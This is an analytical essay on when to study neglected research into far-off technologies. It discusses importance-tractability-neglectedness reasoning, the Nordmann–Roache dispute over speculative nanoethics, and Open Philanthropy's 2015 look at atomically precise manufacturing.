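# Neglected research on technologies that may be far off: when to study it and when to leave it

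## The argument for ignoring a field, and the two questions it runs together

Some research concerns technologies that do not exist. Chemists have worked out what a factory could make by placing atoms one at a time, and philosophers have written about the ethics of machines that nobody can yet build. Such technologies may arrive in ten years, in a hundred, or never, and the people who could study them could also study malaria or solar cells. Deciding whether to study such a technology now, later or not at all is part of the long-standing problem of how to allocate research effort. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce published a note on the economy of research in 1879. In *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research*, Wible (1994) interprets the note as an economic model of how scientists choose projects.

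Six groups have had to make this decision in public: ethicists arguing over speculative nanotechnology, funders considering a first look at atomically precise manufacturing, researchers asking how much study emulating brains in software deserves, people planning in 2015 for AI risks whose timing was unknown, cryptographers preparing for quantum computers, and AI strategists in 2026 choosing which questions to leave for later.

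One argument for leaving such a field alone goes as follows.

1. Few people study the field.
2. Nobody knows when its technology will arrive, or whether it will arrive at all.
3. Research effort is scarce, and the same people and money could do other work.
4. So the field may be ignored.

Ben Snodin sets out a version of this argument in *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area* (2022). He has a relevant doctorate and had spent about nine months of full-time work on the subject, which is how to make the arrival of advanced nanotechnology go well rather than how to build it. He writes that someone might think the technology is too distant and its nature too unclear for anyone to make progress, or that another area, such as AI safety, matters so much more that nanotechnology should get nothing. He doesn't hold either position, though he finds both reasonable.

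The premises may all be true, but the argument confuses whether anyone should study the field at all (the field question) with where the next researcher or grant should go (the ranking question). Scarcity matters to the ranking question because effort spent in one place is lost to another. An unknown arrival date matters to it because it lowers the expected benefit, and the number of people already at work matters because it affects how much one more could add. A field might rank fortieth on these grounds, but somebody should still study it if the world has enough researchers to reach the fortieth place.

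To justify ignoring a low-priority field, the argument needs a fourth premise, that even the first unit of effort would do more good elsewhere. The conclusion then follows, and the premise is surely true for some fields. But it needs its own evidence, which the other three premises do not provide.

Philosophers of science draw a similar distinction. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, separate absolute pursuit-worthiness (whether an idea is worth working on at all, given its likely gains and costs) from comparative pursuit-worthiness (whether it is a better use of limited resources than a rival). They also distinguish pursuing an idea from accepting it, so a person can sensibly work on something without believing it. In a footnote they ask whether every such judgment is comparative, since even an apparently absolute one might weigh research against eating ice cream.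 They answer that an idea with costs and no gain in knowledge is not worth pursuing whatever the alternatives. The field question is less absolute than that, because even the first researcher would have to be drawn from other work. The comparison covers everyone who might do the work, rather than one person choosing a topic.

Peirce's rule in *Economy of Research* covers both questions. He advises starting with the most rewarding study and continuing until further work on it is no more worthwhile than starting another, then advancing both together until a third is equally worthwhile, and so on. Under this rule, researchers leave a low-ranked field until later. Peirce also allowed that they may never study it, because on some subjects it may not be worth getting any information at all.

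Two concepts from economics are central here. Marginal value is the good done by one more unit of effort, given the effort already spent. Opportunity cost is the value of the best thing the same effort could have done instead. *How Good Is NLP?* (2021), a paper on how researchers in language technology might choose topics by social impact, makes both depend on the researcher. It calculates the expected impact of researcher *r* on technology *t* by multiplying the probability that *r* succeeds, which depends on *r*'s skills, by the impact of success. Two people can therefore reach different but correct answers about the same field.

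### Feasibility, date and form

The premise that nobody knows when or whether a technology will arrive merges three uncertainties that should be considered separately. The first is feasibility, or whether anyone can build the technology at all. The second is the arrival date, or when the technology will be usable enough to matter. This is best stated as a spread of probabilities that includes "never". The third is form, or what the technology will look like and be able to do.

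Snodin gives estimates for advanced nanotechnology, though he calls the numbers made up and unstable. He puts the chance that it is feasible in principle between 20% and 70%. Assuming it is feasible, his median arrival date is about 2110. Without that assumption, he gives a 4–5% chance of arrival by 2040. He also notes that if the chance of feasibility is below 50%, there is no median date, because arrival never becomes as likely as not. Someone who believes a technology is probably a century away may therefore have no grounds for believing it is probably impossible, and vice versa.

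How likely a technology is to be feasible also depends on how broadly it is defined. Snodin considers atomically precise manufacturing, a proposed technology for building large objects with atomic precision. He guesses a 5–25% chance that a version that could make a wide range of high-performance products cheaply and fast is feasible. When he widens the definition to include technologies of similar power that rely less on stiff machines or mechanical positioning, his guess roughly triples. Showing that one design cannot work is therefore weaker evidence against the broader class than it may seem.

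These uncertainties also call for different responses. Physicists can sometimes reduce doubt about feasibility now, by calculation. Doubt about the date affects whether to work now or wait. Snodin expects a long development with clear warning signs, which favours waiting, although he thinks some of the preparatory work has to happen in sequence. Doubt about the form a technology will take could make the work worse. The EA Forum's *Timing of existential risk mitigation* gives this as a reason to favour near-term risks, since people are short-sighted about the nature of later ones. It adds that people living later will be there to deal with later risks.

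### Neglectedness and the three-factor product

Neglectedness means how little effort a field receives relative to its importance, so a field with three researchers is not neglected if its subject is trivial. Usage varies, and *Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability (Effective Altruism Definitions Sequence)* uses the word to mean marginal value, the good that one additional person would do.

The best-known method for comparing fields comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out where effort does the most good. According to the EA Forum's *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky first developed it around 2013 at the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Owen Cotton-Barratt of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave it a quantitative form in late 2014. The EA Forum writes the three factors as fractions:

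- importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in effort
- neglectedness = percentage increase in effort ÷ extra unit of effort

When importance, tractability and neglectedness are multiplied, the middle terms cancel, which leaves the good done per extra unit of effort. For example, if solving 1% of a problem does 10 units of good, a 1% increase in effort solves 0.2% of it, and 50 people already work on it, then one more person raises effort by 2% and does 10 × 0.2 × 2 = 4 units of good. In this formula, "neglectedness" depends only on how much effort already goes into the problem, and importance is a separate factor.

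*Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (2024) points out that the product is true by definition, whatever the relation between effort and results, and so on its own gives no information about the prospects of future work. Estimating those prospects requires an assumption about that relation. In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt (2014) supplies one for problems whose difficulty nobody knows to within a factor of ten. He assumes that a problem is solved once total effort reaches an unknown threshold, and that the threshold's probability is spread evenly over a logarithmic scale up to a limit *y*. Each doubling of effort then has the same chance of success. After *z* units of effort without success, the chance that the next unit solves the problem is 1/(*z* ln(*y*/*z*)). With ten times as much past effort, the chance is roughly a tenth as large, apart from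 the slow change in the logarithm.

In *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014) he turns this into a value for work done now instead of a year later, *kB*/*z*, where *B* is the benefit of having the solution a year sooner and *k* stands for tractability. He breaks *k* down as

*k* = θ × *p* / ln(*y*/*z*)

Here *p* is the probability of success by the time effort reaches *y*, and θ is a correction for cases that the model fits badly. If a technology is almost certainly impossible, like a perpetual motion machine, *p* is tiny, and so is the whole value. If it is plainly out of reach for a long time, like sending people to other stars, θ makes the value tiny instead. Otherwise, the remaining term is the logarithm, which Cotton-Barratt notes rarely changes the answer by more than a factor of ten or so.

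He applies a simplified version to nuclear fusion. He assumes annual spending of $5 billion, an annual benefit of $1 trillion, and a 50% chance of success by the time total spending has grown a hundredfold. With these inputs, which are rough guesses, an extra dollar yields about $22 of benefit to society. So not knowing whether or when a problem will be solved does not by itself make the value of research small.

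Fusion researchers are trying to build the technology they study, but many people who study distant technologies are preparing for something that others may build. For them, the chance that the technology never arrives fits better in the importance factor, because it reduces the good that preparation can do. Placing this doubt in either factor gives the same product, as long as it is counted only once.

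The formula breaks down when a field has no researchers, which is the case that matters for the field question, because the first researcher would increase effort by an infinite percentage. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours avoids this in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* by assuming that at least $1 million already goes to any problem, unless a comprehensive search has shown otherwise. This sensibly guards against overlooking obscure work, but if a field really is empty, someone has to estimate directly what the first person would achieve.

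### One field, two researchers

If an established field has 99 researchers and the *n*th adds 1,000/*n* units of good, the hundredth would add 10. If a speculative field has no researchers and the *n*th would add 12/*n*, the first would add 12, the second 6 and the third 4. The figures for the speculative field already allow for the chance that the technology never comes.

An immunologist whose training suits the established field would be twice as productive there as the average newcomer. Her work would add 20 there and 12 in the speculative field, so the speculative field ranks low for her and she stays out of it. A physicist with no such advantage would add 10 in the established field and 12 in the speculative one, so he should become the speculative field's first researcher. The next average newcomer would then add 10 in the established field and 6 in the speculative one, and so joins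 the established field. By Peirce's rule, the speculative field does not get a second person until the established one has 166 people.

A physicist who becomes the first researcher in the speculative field adds 12 units of good there and gives up the 10 that a hundredth researcher would add to the established field. The 99 people already in the established field do about 52 units each on average, which makes 12 look like a waste, but the physicist would not add that average by joining them. If the first researcher in the speculative field would add only 8 units, no average newcomer should enter it, and the case for ignoring the field succeeds. The premises about small numbers, unknown dates and scarce effort are the same in both versions, so the conclusion depends on whether the figure is 12 or 8.

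Snodin would rank nanotechnology strategy a bit below biological risk, AI safety and AI governance for an aspiring researcher equally suited to all four. Yet he wanted two or three people each spending at least half their time on it within three years, when the people who shared his long-term concerns together devoted at most half a full-time post to it. He expected to find enough recruits who were better suited to nanotechnology than to the other fields.

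Whether to ignore a field depends on who is deciding. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) warns that the three-factor method can guide an individual researcher but does not suit whole research communities or grantmakers, because if an entire community abandoned its crowded problems, those problems would become neglected. 80,000 Hours likewise advises large groups to spread over several areas. A speculative field can just as easily end up with nobody in it, if every researcher correctly judges it to be her second-best option. Only someone who compares across researchers, such as a funder, is in a position to notice whether one of them should have been paid to enter it.

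### Two readings of an empty field

People draw opposite conclusions when few others work on a problem. Some expect the first work to be cheap and valuable, because people take the easiest gains first. 80,000 Hours points to health care in poor countries, where about $5,000 can save a life, partly because the problem gets so much less attention than medicine in rich countries. Others conclude that people have already looked and found nothing.

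The hopeful reading is less certain where a field has no settled concepts. Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson expect early progress in research on reducing existential risk to be slow, because the first researchers must clarify vague problems before anyone can solve them. In their model, the value of research rises along an S-shaped curve, so a newcomer may do more good once a field has found its central questions than at the start.

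We can't tell which reading is right by counting researchers. Duerr and Fischer recount how work on general relativity stagnated between about 1925 and 1955 and the subject drifted out of mainstream physics. In the later 1950s, researchers returned to it and results picked up again.

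## The ethics of speculative nanotechnology: Nordmann against Roache

Nanotechnology is the engineering of matter at the scale of billionths of a metre. The word covers both antibacterial coatings and imagined machines that would build goods atom by atom. In 2003, when there was little research on the ethics of nanotechnology, three researchers at the University of Toronto warned that the science was advancing rapidly while the ethics lagged, and that only closing this gap could prevent a moratorium on nanomaterials. By 2009 the ethics of nanotechnology had its own journal, at least ten books and more than 100 papers and reports, according to *Mind the gap revisited* (Nordmann and Rip, 2009). Nordmann and Rip thought that much of this work addressed the wrong questions.

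Alfred Nordmann had already made the case against such work in *If and Then* (2007), published in the first volume of *NanoEthics*. He is a philosopher and historian of science at the Technical University of Darmstadt, and describes himself as a reluctant ethicist.

### From "if" to "then"

Nordmann begins with a fault in reasoning that he calls the "if and then" syndrome. A writer starts with a technology that might be possible and moves on to a consequence that seems to need attention now. By the end of the sentence, the writer has stopped treating the technology as doubtful. He gives these examples:

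- If engineers can connect brains directly to machines, then machines that read minds threaten our privacy.
- If molecular manufacturing is achievable within 20 to 50 years, then we need to prepare for global abundance and reorganise our economies.
- If intelligent machines act more and more on their own, then we need to change criminal law to hold them responsible.
- If chip-based diagnosis and genetic screening become standard, then many more people will learn that they have a disease nobody can treat.
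- If science can extend life indefinitely, then objecting to the research amounts to murder, or at least to abandoning a dying person.

An if-then statement about a future technology can be reasonable, but it misleads people who act on the "then" part alone. Suppose a technology has a 2% chance of arriving and, if it arrives, a 90% chance of causing a particular harm. The chance of that harm from the technology is 1.8%, but a reader who forgets the "if" will prepare for a chance of 90%.

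The life-extension example shows how this can create a duty to act. Nordmann accepts that if we could conquer ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was a form of killing. In the shortened version, anyone who doubts today that the research will succeed is complicit in murder, however remote success is.

People can also drop the "if" when they extend a trend. Nordmann quotes the draft minutes of a 2006 workshop on devices that let completely immobile patients spell words by concentrating. Patients had gone from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 bits, or about five letters, and the minutes suggested that at a similar rate of progress they might match natural speech by 2020. But "a similar rate" is vague. Patients would reach 150 words a minute in about 2013 if speed kept growing twentyfold every four years, but only about four words a minute in 2020 if it kept rising by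 9.5 bits a minute each year. Nordmann objects instead that no trend leads from operating a device by concentration to transmitting thoughts, because philosophers and scientists have not settled whether a thought is something inside one person's brain.

He is less fair to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom he accuses of reversing the burden of proof. Bostrom wrote in 2006 that any scenario for 2050 without human-level artificial intelligence makes a big assumption that could well be false, and that it is therefore important to consider the alternative. Nordmann takes this to mean that we must take seriously anything we can't prove impossible. But Bostrom only asks people to consider a possibility, which is much less than preparing for it as a fact. Someone who refuses to consider it needs a reason to think the chance is small.

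Nordmann sees the response to global warming as a better model. Publics and politicians first satisfied themselves that the trend was real, or at least highly plausible, and then looked for ways to slow it, rather than calling for an ethics of life under water. He wants people to investigate the "if" before the "then". *Against nanoethics*, a post on the blog Soft Machines about a meeting with him, lists several proposals from another of his papers. A scientific academy should report on whether molecular manufacturing is a real possibility. Historians and statisticians should assess the claim that technology as a whole advances exponentially. Scientists and engineers should say publicly which physically possible things are also technically feasible.

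Nordmann objects to ethicists working out the consequences of molecular manufacturing before anyone has checked whether it can exist. He doesn't object to all study of it, since his own proposals are for research on speculative technologies.

### Which objections depend on scarce effort

Nordmann makes three arguments against speculative ethics: its reasoning is faulty, it wastes scarce attention, and some of its questions are unintelligible. Only the second rests on opportunity cost. He calls ethical concern a scarce resource that people should not squander on incredible futures when current developments demand it. If ethicists had unlimited time, only the first and third arguments would remain. *Against nanoethics* makes a similar distinction, calling opportunity cost a simple consideration and the problems with the reasoning more fundamental.

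Showing that a field's supporters have given a bad argument for studying it removes one reason to study it, but doesn't give us a reason to leave it alone. A careful ethicist could treat the technology as a possibility rather than a certainty, estimate how likely it is, and still find the question worth a month's work.

However, speculative ethics could also do harm. According to Nordmann and Rip, philosophers who discuss the ethics of nanotechnology make its power and promise seem more credible, which is why its most visionary promoters are the first to call for ethical debate. Worries about the most futuristic visions can also make ordinary research look suspect. If the harm were large enough, even the first researcher in a field would do more harm than good, and the field should stay empty however many researchers were available. That would answer the field question as well as the ranking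 question. But Nordmann and Rip don't measure how much ethicists have changed people's beliefs. The objection is also weak against work that tests a forecast instead of assuming it.

Nordmann's more ambitious charge is that the claim that a radically changed human being would be better is unintelligible. To make it, we need a standpoint from which to compare whole people in their social settings, and he argues that we don't have one because we cannot imagine ourselves as something other than we are. He asks whether humanity would be better off if more people were like Gandhi or Martin Luther King, and wonders whether a crowd of them would start fighting. Advocates of enhancement avoid the difficulty by treating a person as a set of functions and imagining an improvement in each, such as a longer life, a higher jump or faster thinking. In his view, they are then no longer asking about human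 beings but about how to optimise a technical system.

Even if this argument is right, it applies only to claims about transcending human limits. We can understand the questions of who may use recordings of brain activity, who should be responsible for damage caused by a machine, and how very cheap goods would affect an economy. Of the five examples, the argument applies only to indefinite life extension, and even there a person can understand what another healthy decade would mean without imagining a new kind of being.

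Nordmann also accepts that imagined cases can be useful. Descartes did not have to believe in his deceiving demon to learn from it. People can likewise learn something about themselves from being asked whether they would choose their present body and mind. Nordmann sees nothing wrong with public debate about enhancement or molecular manufacturing if it helps a society reflect on itself. He objects when people present such debate as foresight.

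### The cost of being unprepared

Supporters of early work had an answer to the argument about scarce attention. The editors of a 2007 book on nanoethics wrote that advanced nanotechnology could be disruptive enough to merit consideration even if it was a remote possibility. They suggested that raising irrelevant concerns does less harm than being unprepared. Nordmann and Rip reply that this comparison leaves out the other ethical questions that would get less attention, which may matter more.

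Let *p* be the chance that the technology arrives, *D* the harm that early ethical work would prevent if it did, and *c* the direct cost of the work. The editors compare *pD* with *c*, which is only a few salaries, so *pD* will nearly always be larger for a disruptive technology. Nordmann and Rip would instead compare *pD* with *a*, the value of the best alternative use of the same resources. If *p* is 1% and *D* is 1,000 units, the early work is worth 10 units, which is far more than a direct cost of 2 but less than an alternative worth 15. If *p* is 2%, the early work is worth 20 units, which is more than the alternative.

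Nordmann and Rip don't put numbers on these quantities, but they give two examples of work they think speculation has crowded out. One is on deep-brain stimulation, in which doctors send electrical pulses into the brain through implanted electrodes. It can greatly help patients with Parkinson's disease, but it can also alter moods and even personalities. Nordmann had pointed out in 2007 that such devices already act on the brain at the flick of a switch, while ethicists worried about devices that would read thoughts. The other is on remote patient monitoring, which was likely to change relations between doctors, patients and hospitals but had received relatively little attention from nanoethicists.

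They contrast these with the thought-reading implants that many nanoethicists were discussing. The brain adapts to an implant, and other parts of it may take over functions, so nobody could predict how the combined system would behave. The scenarios also assumed that linguistics, cognitive psychology and neurophysiology would advance as quickly as sensors and imaging, although those subjects tend to advance much more slowly. Nordmann and Rip make a similar point about medical tests. More data about a patient has little use until researchers show a causal link to a disease, so ethicists who discuss the burden of too much diagnostic knowledge may be assuming knowledge that doctors don't have.

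These examples make it plausible that speculative ethics drew effort away from neglected topics, but they don't establish it. The complaint is that nanoethicists overlooked the mood effects of brain stimulation, but medical ethicists might have been studying them under another name, in which case one more person would have added less. We also don't know that the people who wrote speculative ethics would otherwise have worked on the neglected topics. Nordmann and Rip describe a market for nanoethics, in which ethicists responded to demand with an over-supply of speculation. If the grand promises brought in money that nobody would have spent on the ethics of remote monitoring, speculative ethics took less from other work than its volume suggests.

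### Roache's reply

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in *NanoEthics* in 2008. She argued that if ethicists avoided every scenario that seemed too speculative, they would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important projects in ethics. She considered the question of speculation a distraction, and thought ethicists, scientists and others should work on whatever would do most to promote what is valuable, whether or not the issue is current or likely to arise.

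Her case relies partly on outcomes that are unlikely but severe. Some ethicists had proposed a precautionary principle that would consider only credible threats. Roache objected that even ordinary cost-benefit analysis is more cautious than this, because it recommends preparing for a very unlikely outcome if it is bad enough. In the notation above, we can't dismiss an outcome because *p* is small without also knowing *D*.

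This is a good reply to anyone who would exclude a topic merely because it is speculative, because such a rule would treat a 1% chance of a minor nuisance the same as a 1% chance of a catastrophe.

But Roache doesn't refute Nordmann's claim about where the effort should go. He could accept her principle and still argue that the mood effects of brain stimulation are more worth studying than thought-reading machines. To show that he was wrong, she would have to compare particular topics, estimating how likely each problem is and how much an ethicist could do about it. Since both think attention should go where it does the most good, her reply turns the dispute into one about how to rank topics, which depends on those estimates.

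Roache also says little about Nordmann's other two arguments, which concern faulty reasoning and unintelligibility. She says that they do not by themselves make a compelling case against speculation, and she doubts that the problem of unintelligibility exists at all. She seems right about faulty reasoning, since people can speculate without treating a hypothetical as fact. The charge of unintelligibility needed a fuller answer, at least for radical enhancement.

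Roache and Nordmann have one real disagreement about method, which is whether ethicists need to estimate how likely a technology is. Roache's principle needs such estimates, however rough. Nordmann is inconsistent. He writes that ethicists should judge envisioned technologies by their likelihood and merit, but later that a critic of life-extension research need not decide whether cell-repairing robots are more plausible than better public health. He says it is enough to question the visions behind research that is already being funded. This works for criticising a current programme, but it doesn't help a funder choose between two programmes that don't yet exist.

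Roache's principle is hard to apply when nobody can estimate the probability. Eline de Jong (2025), in *Ethics Readiness of Technology*, notes that risk is usually defined as probability multiplied by impact, which is a problem when the probabilities are completely unknown. She still accepts that unlikely scenarios may deserve serious attention when the impact could be vast. But somebody can always imagine a bigger disaster, and if nobody can estimate its probability, all the effort will go to the most extravagant story.

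*D* includes only the harm that early work would prevent. An ethicist who works on an enormous catastrophe decades ahead may be able to prevent almost none of it. Roache's argument shows that early work can be worthwhile, but in each case someone still has to explain what the work would change.

### Steering early and understanding late

Besides choosing between topics, researchers can choose when to work on one. The best-known idea about this timing comes from David Collingridge's 1980 book on the social control of technology. As de Jong explains the Collingridge dilemma, people can shape a technology most easily at an early stage, when they know little about its consequences. Later they understand the consequences better, but the technology is embedded in society and hard to change.

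In the most patient of the strategies that Nordmann describes, ethicists join a debate only once a concrete issue has appeared. His example is the toxicity of nanoparticles, a genuine problem that appeared after some waiting and led to a new discussion of risk. Collingridge's argument raises a problem for this strategy, because by the time an issue appears, it may be too late for discussion to make a difference.

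Even given the dilemma, ethical work may be most valuable midway through a technology's development rather than at the start. Suppose its usefulness is the product of how far people can still steer the technology and how well they understand it, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Early on, these might be 0.9 and 0.1, which gives 0.09. Midway they might be 0.6 and 0.5, which gives 0.30, and late on 0.2 and 0.9, which gives 0.18. With these invented figures, work is most useful midway, and late work is more useful than early work. Sergio Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation?*, quotes a similar aim from the responsible innovation literature, that intervention should be "early enough to be constructive but late enough to be meaningful".

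For a technology that may be a century away, the dilemma is a weaker argument for starting now than people sometimes suppose, because both understanding and control may be close to zero in the earliest period. Once engineers have laboratories, prototypes and rival designs, an ethicist can influence which design they choose. Before that, there may be only a research agenda and a set of promises to influence, and decisions about them may not last until the technology arrives.

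Collingridge's remedy was to keep technologies flexible, so that people could correct them as problems appeared. De Jong finds this insufficient. Designers need some foresight to know what to keep flexible, and in practice flexibility often amounts to a periodic review. Some risks also come from a technology's core capability. For example, a large quantum computer could break current security systems, and a more adaptable design would not fully remove that risk.

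### Speculation that does not depend on a forecast

Several writers take positions between Nordmann and Roache by asking what speculative work is for. The German philosopher Armin Grunwald accepts speculation about future technologies if those who speculate make clear what kind of knowledge their claims rest on and don't present the result as applied ethics, which is meant to guide decisions. He would call it explorative philosophy, which includes the study of knowledge, human nature and the meanings people give to a technology.

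Grunwald's distinction between applied ethics and explorative philosophy affects when speculative work becomes useful. An applied ethicist's privacy rules for thought-reading machines do no good until the machines exist, but an explorative philosopher can already learn something by asking why people find the idea of such machines credible. The distinction therefore leaves room for some speculative work without the urgency that Nordmann objected to, though it does not settle how many people should do it.

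Urueña reaches a similar position by distinguishing four ways in which people use imagined futures. The last column of the table shows each way applied to an implant that reads thoughts.

| Mode | What people do with an imagined future | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive | Treat it as what will probably happen | Draft privacy rules for the year when the implant is due |
| Strategic | Treat it as a goal to reach or avoid, and plan the route | Identify research decisions that would lead to the implant or prevent it |
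| Exploratory | Compare several plausible futures without betting on one | Ask patients, doctors and engineers how various implants might change care |
| Critical-hermeneutic | Examine the assumptions and interests behind it | Ask who promises the implant, on what evidence, and who gains from the promise |

Urueña argues that Nordmann's criticism applies mainly to the predictive mode, and reconstructs two of the 2007 examples step by step to show this. In the brain-interface example, an ethicist assumes that the interface is possible, treats mind-reading as its likely result, rules out other futures and infers a threat to privacy. Urueña classes this as prediction. In the molecular-manufacturing example, the ethicist also treats abundance as something society must plan for, which combines prediction with strategy. Someone comparing several futures is less likely to make the mistake, because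 each scenario reminds them that the others are possible. The critical mode is close to what Nordmann himself recommends, which he calls vision assessment.

This answers the charge of faulty reasoning better than it answers the argument that ethicists' time is scarce. A workshop that compares four futures takes as much of an ethicist's time as one that predicts a single future. Urueña recognises the problem and adds that scholars who examine a much-hyped technology, including his own colleagues, also benefit from the hype.

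Bioethicists have argued that speculation can be useful even if the technology never comes. In *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics*, Tess Johnson and Elizabeth Chloe Romanis (2023) discuss the artificial placenta, a device that might one day carry a pregnancy outside the body, partly as a way to see present problems more clearly. Ethicists who imagined it in today's hospitals found that doctors could use it to pressure pregnant patients, and concluded that medicine should stop framing pregnancy as a conflict between woman and fetus. They could apply that conclusion immediately. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* argues similarly that speculation about information technology can bring out values and questions that people would otherwise miss.

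When speculation about a technology is useful now, the chance that the technology will arrive hardly matters. If a study of artificial placentas improves maternity care today, the researchers don't have to multiply the benefit by the probability that anyone builds the device. They do have to show that they learned something by imagining the device that they would not have learned by studying maternity care directly. Johnson and Romanis ask researchers to be clear about where the value of their speculation comes from, and to avoid writing as if the technology were inevitable. Johnson and Romanis also defend speculation as preparation for later practical work, and for that purpose the chance of arrival does matter.

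De Jong builds on these distinctions by proposing "ethics readiness levels", modelled on the scale that engineers use to rate a technology's maturity. At low levels, ethicists should mostly examine the meanings, promises and concepts that surround a technology. As it matures and its effects become clearer, they should assess outcomes in more detail. Ethicists would then not have to work out the detailed consequences of a machine that has no design. The levels only help them choose which kind of question to ask about a technology, however, and funders would still have to decide which technologies deserve any work.

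The same problem has come up with quantum technology. In *From Nano to Quantum*, Shelley-Egan and De Jong (2025) judge that the field is at roughly the stage nanotechnology had reached in the 2000s. They see ethicists again stressing what is new, partly because novelty attracts funding, and recommend that ethicists first use the lessons of earlier debates.

### The 2007 examples since then

Almost two decades later, Nordmann's examples have turned out differently. Reading mental states from brain signals has become a policy question. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and information drawn from it, Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, and UNESCO adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. The devices have also improved, though more slowly than predicted in the workshop minutes. In 2023, teams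 at Stanford and at the University of California, San Francisco reported implants that let paralysed people communicate at 62 and 78 words a minute, at most about half the speed of ordinary conversation. These implants decoded attempts to speak rather than private thoughts.

Legal responsibility for machines also became a practical question, but European lawmakers approached it differently from the 2007 example. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a special legal status for the most advanced robots. The European Union's 2024 directive on product liability instead treats software, including AI, as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for damage caused by defects. The directive is civil law, whereas the example concerned criminal codes that would hold the machine itself responsible.

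Diagnosis without treatment was hardly a forecast, because it already happened. People at risk of Huntington's disease, which has no cure, have been able to take a direct genetic test since 1993. Nordmann notes that any incurable illness raises the same problem, but he questioned whether nanomedicine would make it much more common.

Molecular manufacturing does not exist, so no government has had to reorganise an economy around it. But the example gave a period of 20 to 50 years, which means 2027 to 2057 if counted from 2007, so the forecast has not yet failed. Nobody can extend life indefinitely either, so whether withholding such a treatment would be murder remains a hypothetical question.

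Two or three successes among these five examples don't show how often speculative ethics is right. Nordmann chose the examples to illustrate a fault in reasoning, so they are not a random sample of the predictions that ethicists were discussing in 2007, and we don't know how many others came to nothing. The number of successes also depends on the standard used. The law on machines, for example, is a success if any legal debate is enough, but not if a machine must stand trial.

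A topic's later importance also doesn't show that early work on it was useful. The neuroscientist Rafael Yuste, who advised Chile's legislators, and his colleagues published proposals for protecting people from misuse of neurotechnology in 2017, ten years after Nordmann's paper and four years before the amendment. Chile's case favours waiting until the technology is closer if the country drew mainly on work from around 2017, but it favours starting early if the 2017 proposals depended on the speculative papers of the 2000s. Someone would have to trace which earlier work the drafters used and ask whether they could have managed without it.

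## Atomically precise manufacturing: whether funders should pay for a first look

Nordmann wanted a scientific academy to report on whether molecular manufacturing is a real possibility before ethicists worked out its consequences. The US National Academy of Sciences had considered the question in a 2006 review that Congress requested, but its committee could not answer it. Funders who took the idea seriously therefore had no expert verdict to rely on. They could ignore the subject, back a full research programme, or pay a little to find out more.

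### What the factory would do, and why scientists disagree about it

Atomically precise manufacturing (APM) means roughly the same as molecular manufacturing. Its best-known advocate, the American engineer Eric Drexler, imagines a desktop factory that follows a data file, as a 3D printer does. It would take in simple molecules made of common elements such as carbon, nitrogen and silicon. Inside, huge numbers of tiny machines would hold reactive molecules and press them together wherever the design needs a bond. Chemists normally let molecules meet at random in a solution, whereas this machinery would control which ones meet, where, and in what order. The factory could also make more factories. In his 1992 book *Nanosystems*, Drexler proposed devices that each perform more than a million operations a second, and factories that assemble a one-kilogram object in under three hours.

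Atomically precise manufacturing is attractive because it could provide cheap computers, strong materials and better medicine. *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), a report by Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, concentrates on the dangers. A small group with a factory of this kind could make weapons quickly and cheaply from ordinary materials. The report's guesses at the most worrying products are new kinds of drones and centrifuges for enriching uranium. It also covers "grey goo", an imagined disaster in which self-copying machines consume the Earth's resources. Drexler thinks this could happen only if someone designed the machines to do it, and that other risks are more likely and would come sooner.

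Something like APM already happens in living cells, where ribosomes join amino acids into proteins with atomic precision. In *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area*, Ben Snodin argues that ribosomes prove nanoscale machines can assemble small molecules into useful products, but not that anyone can build a complex system of very stiff machines that works fast in a vacuum. He gives that about a 50% chance. A working system might still be too unreliable or too expensive to maintain, so he multiplies this by a 10–50% chance that it could make goods for $1,000 a kilogram or less, which gives a 5–25% chance of cheap, fast production.

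Scientists have mostly criticised the more ambitious versions of APM. The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, argued that mechanical fingers for placing single atoms would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go. Drexler replied that his designs used no such fingers. The National Academy committee found no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations, but thought that nobody could yet predict the error rates, speed or efficiency of such a system. It recommended funding experiments. Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive, saying it had seen no evidence for such machines in the peer-reviewed literature and no interest in them from mainstream scientists or industry.

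### Open Philanthropy's shallow investigation

Open Philanthropy uses brief "shallow investigations" to decide whether an area deserves a longer look. Its investigation of APM consisted mainly of conversations with five people: Drexler; Chris Phoenix, who had co-founded an institute to study the technology's risks; the physicists Richard Jones and Philip Moriarty; and Adam Marblestone of MIT, who was an adviser to Open Philanthropy. Nick Beckstead, who wrote the report, disclosed that he had once worked with Drexler and acknowledged that the report relied heavily on Drexler's perspective because so few other people had worked on the subject.

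The interviewees generally found some form of APM plausible in principle, but disagreed about how much of Drexler's vision was realistic. Moriarty thought the method would work only for a limited range of materials. Jones thought it completely unclear how anyone would get from soft machines made of biological molecules to the hard, stiff ones Drexler wanted, though he couldn't rule it out. Drexler and Phoenix suggested that a version powerful enough to change society might take less than ten years, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed, but the other three thought it was further away.

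The optimists and the sceptics agreed that a sudden jump in dangerous capabilities was extremely unlikely to surprise someone watching the field closely, unless a government built APM in a secret project like the one that produced the atomic bomb. Five people are a small sample, and two of them had long championed APM. But people who disagree about the date by decades have different reasons for expecting warning. That makes their agreement more useful to a funder than any of their dates.

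Hardly anyone was working on APM itself. The US government planned to spend more than $1.5 billion on nanotechnology in 2015, but none of it on a focused effort to develop APM. Among the small non-profits for which Open Philanthropy listed accounts, the largest was the Foresight Institute, with an income of about $814,000 in 2013. Beckstead wrote that APM received little attention but did not yet pose a significant risk.

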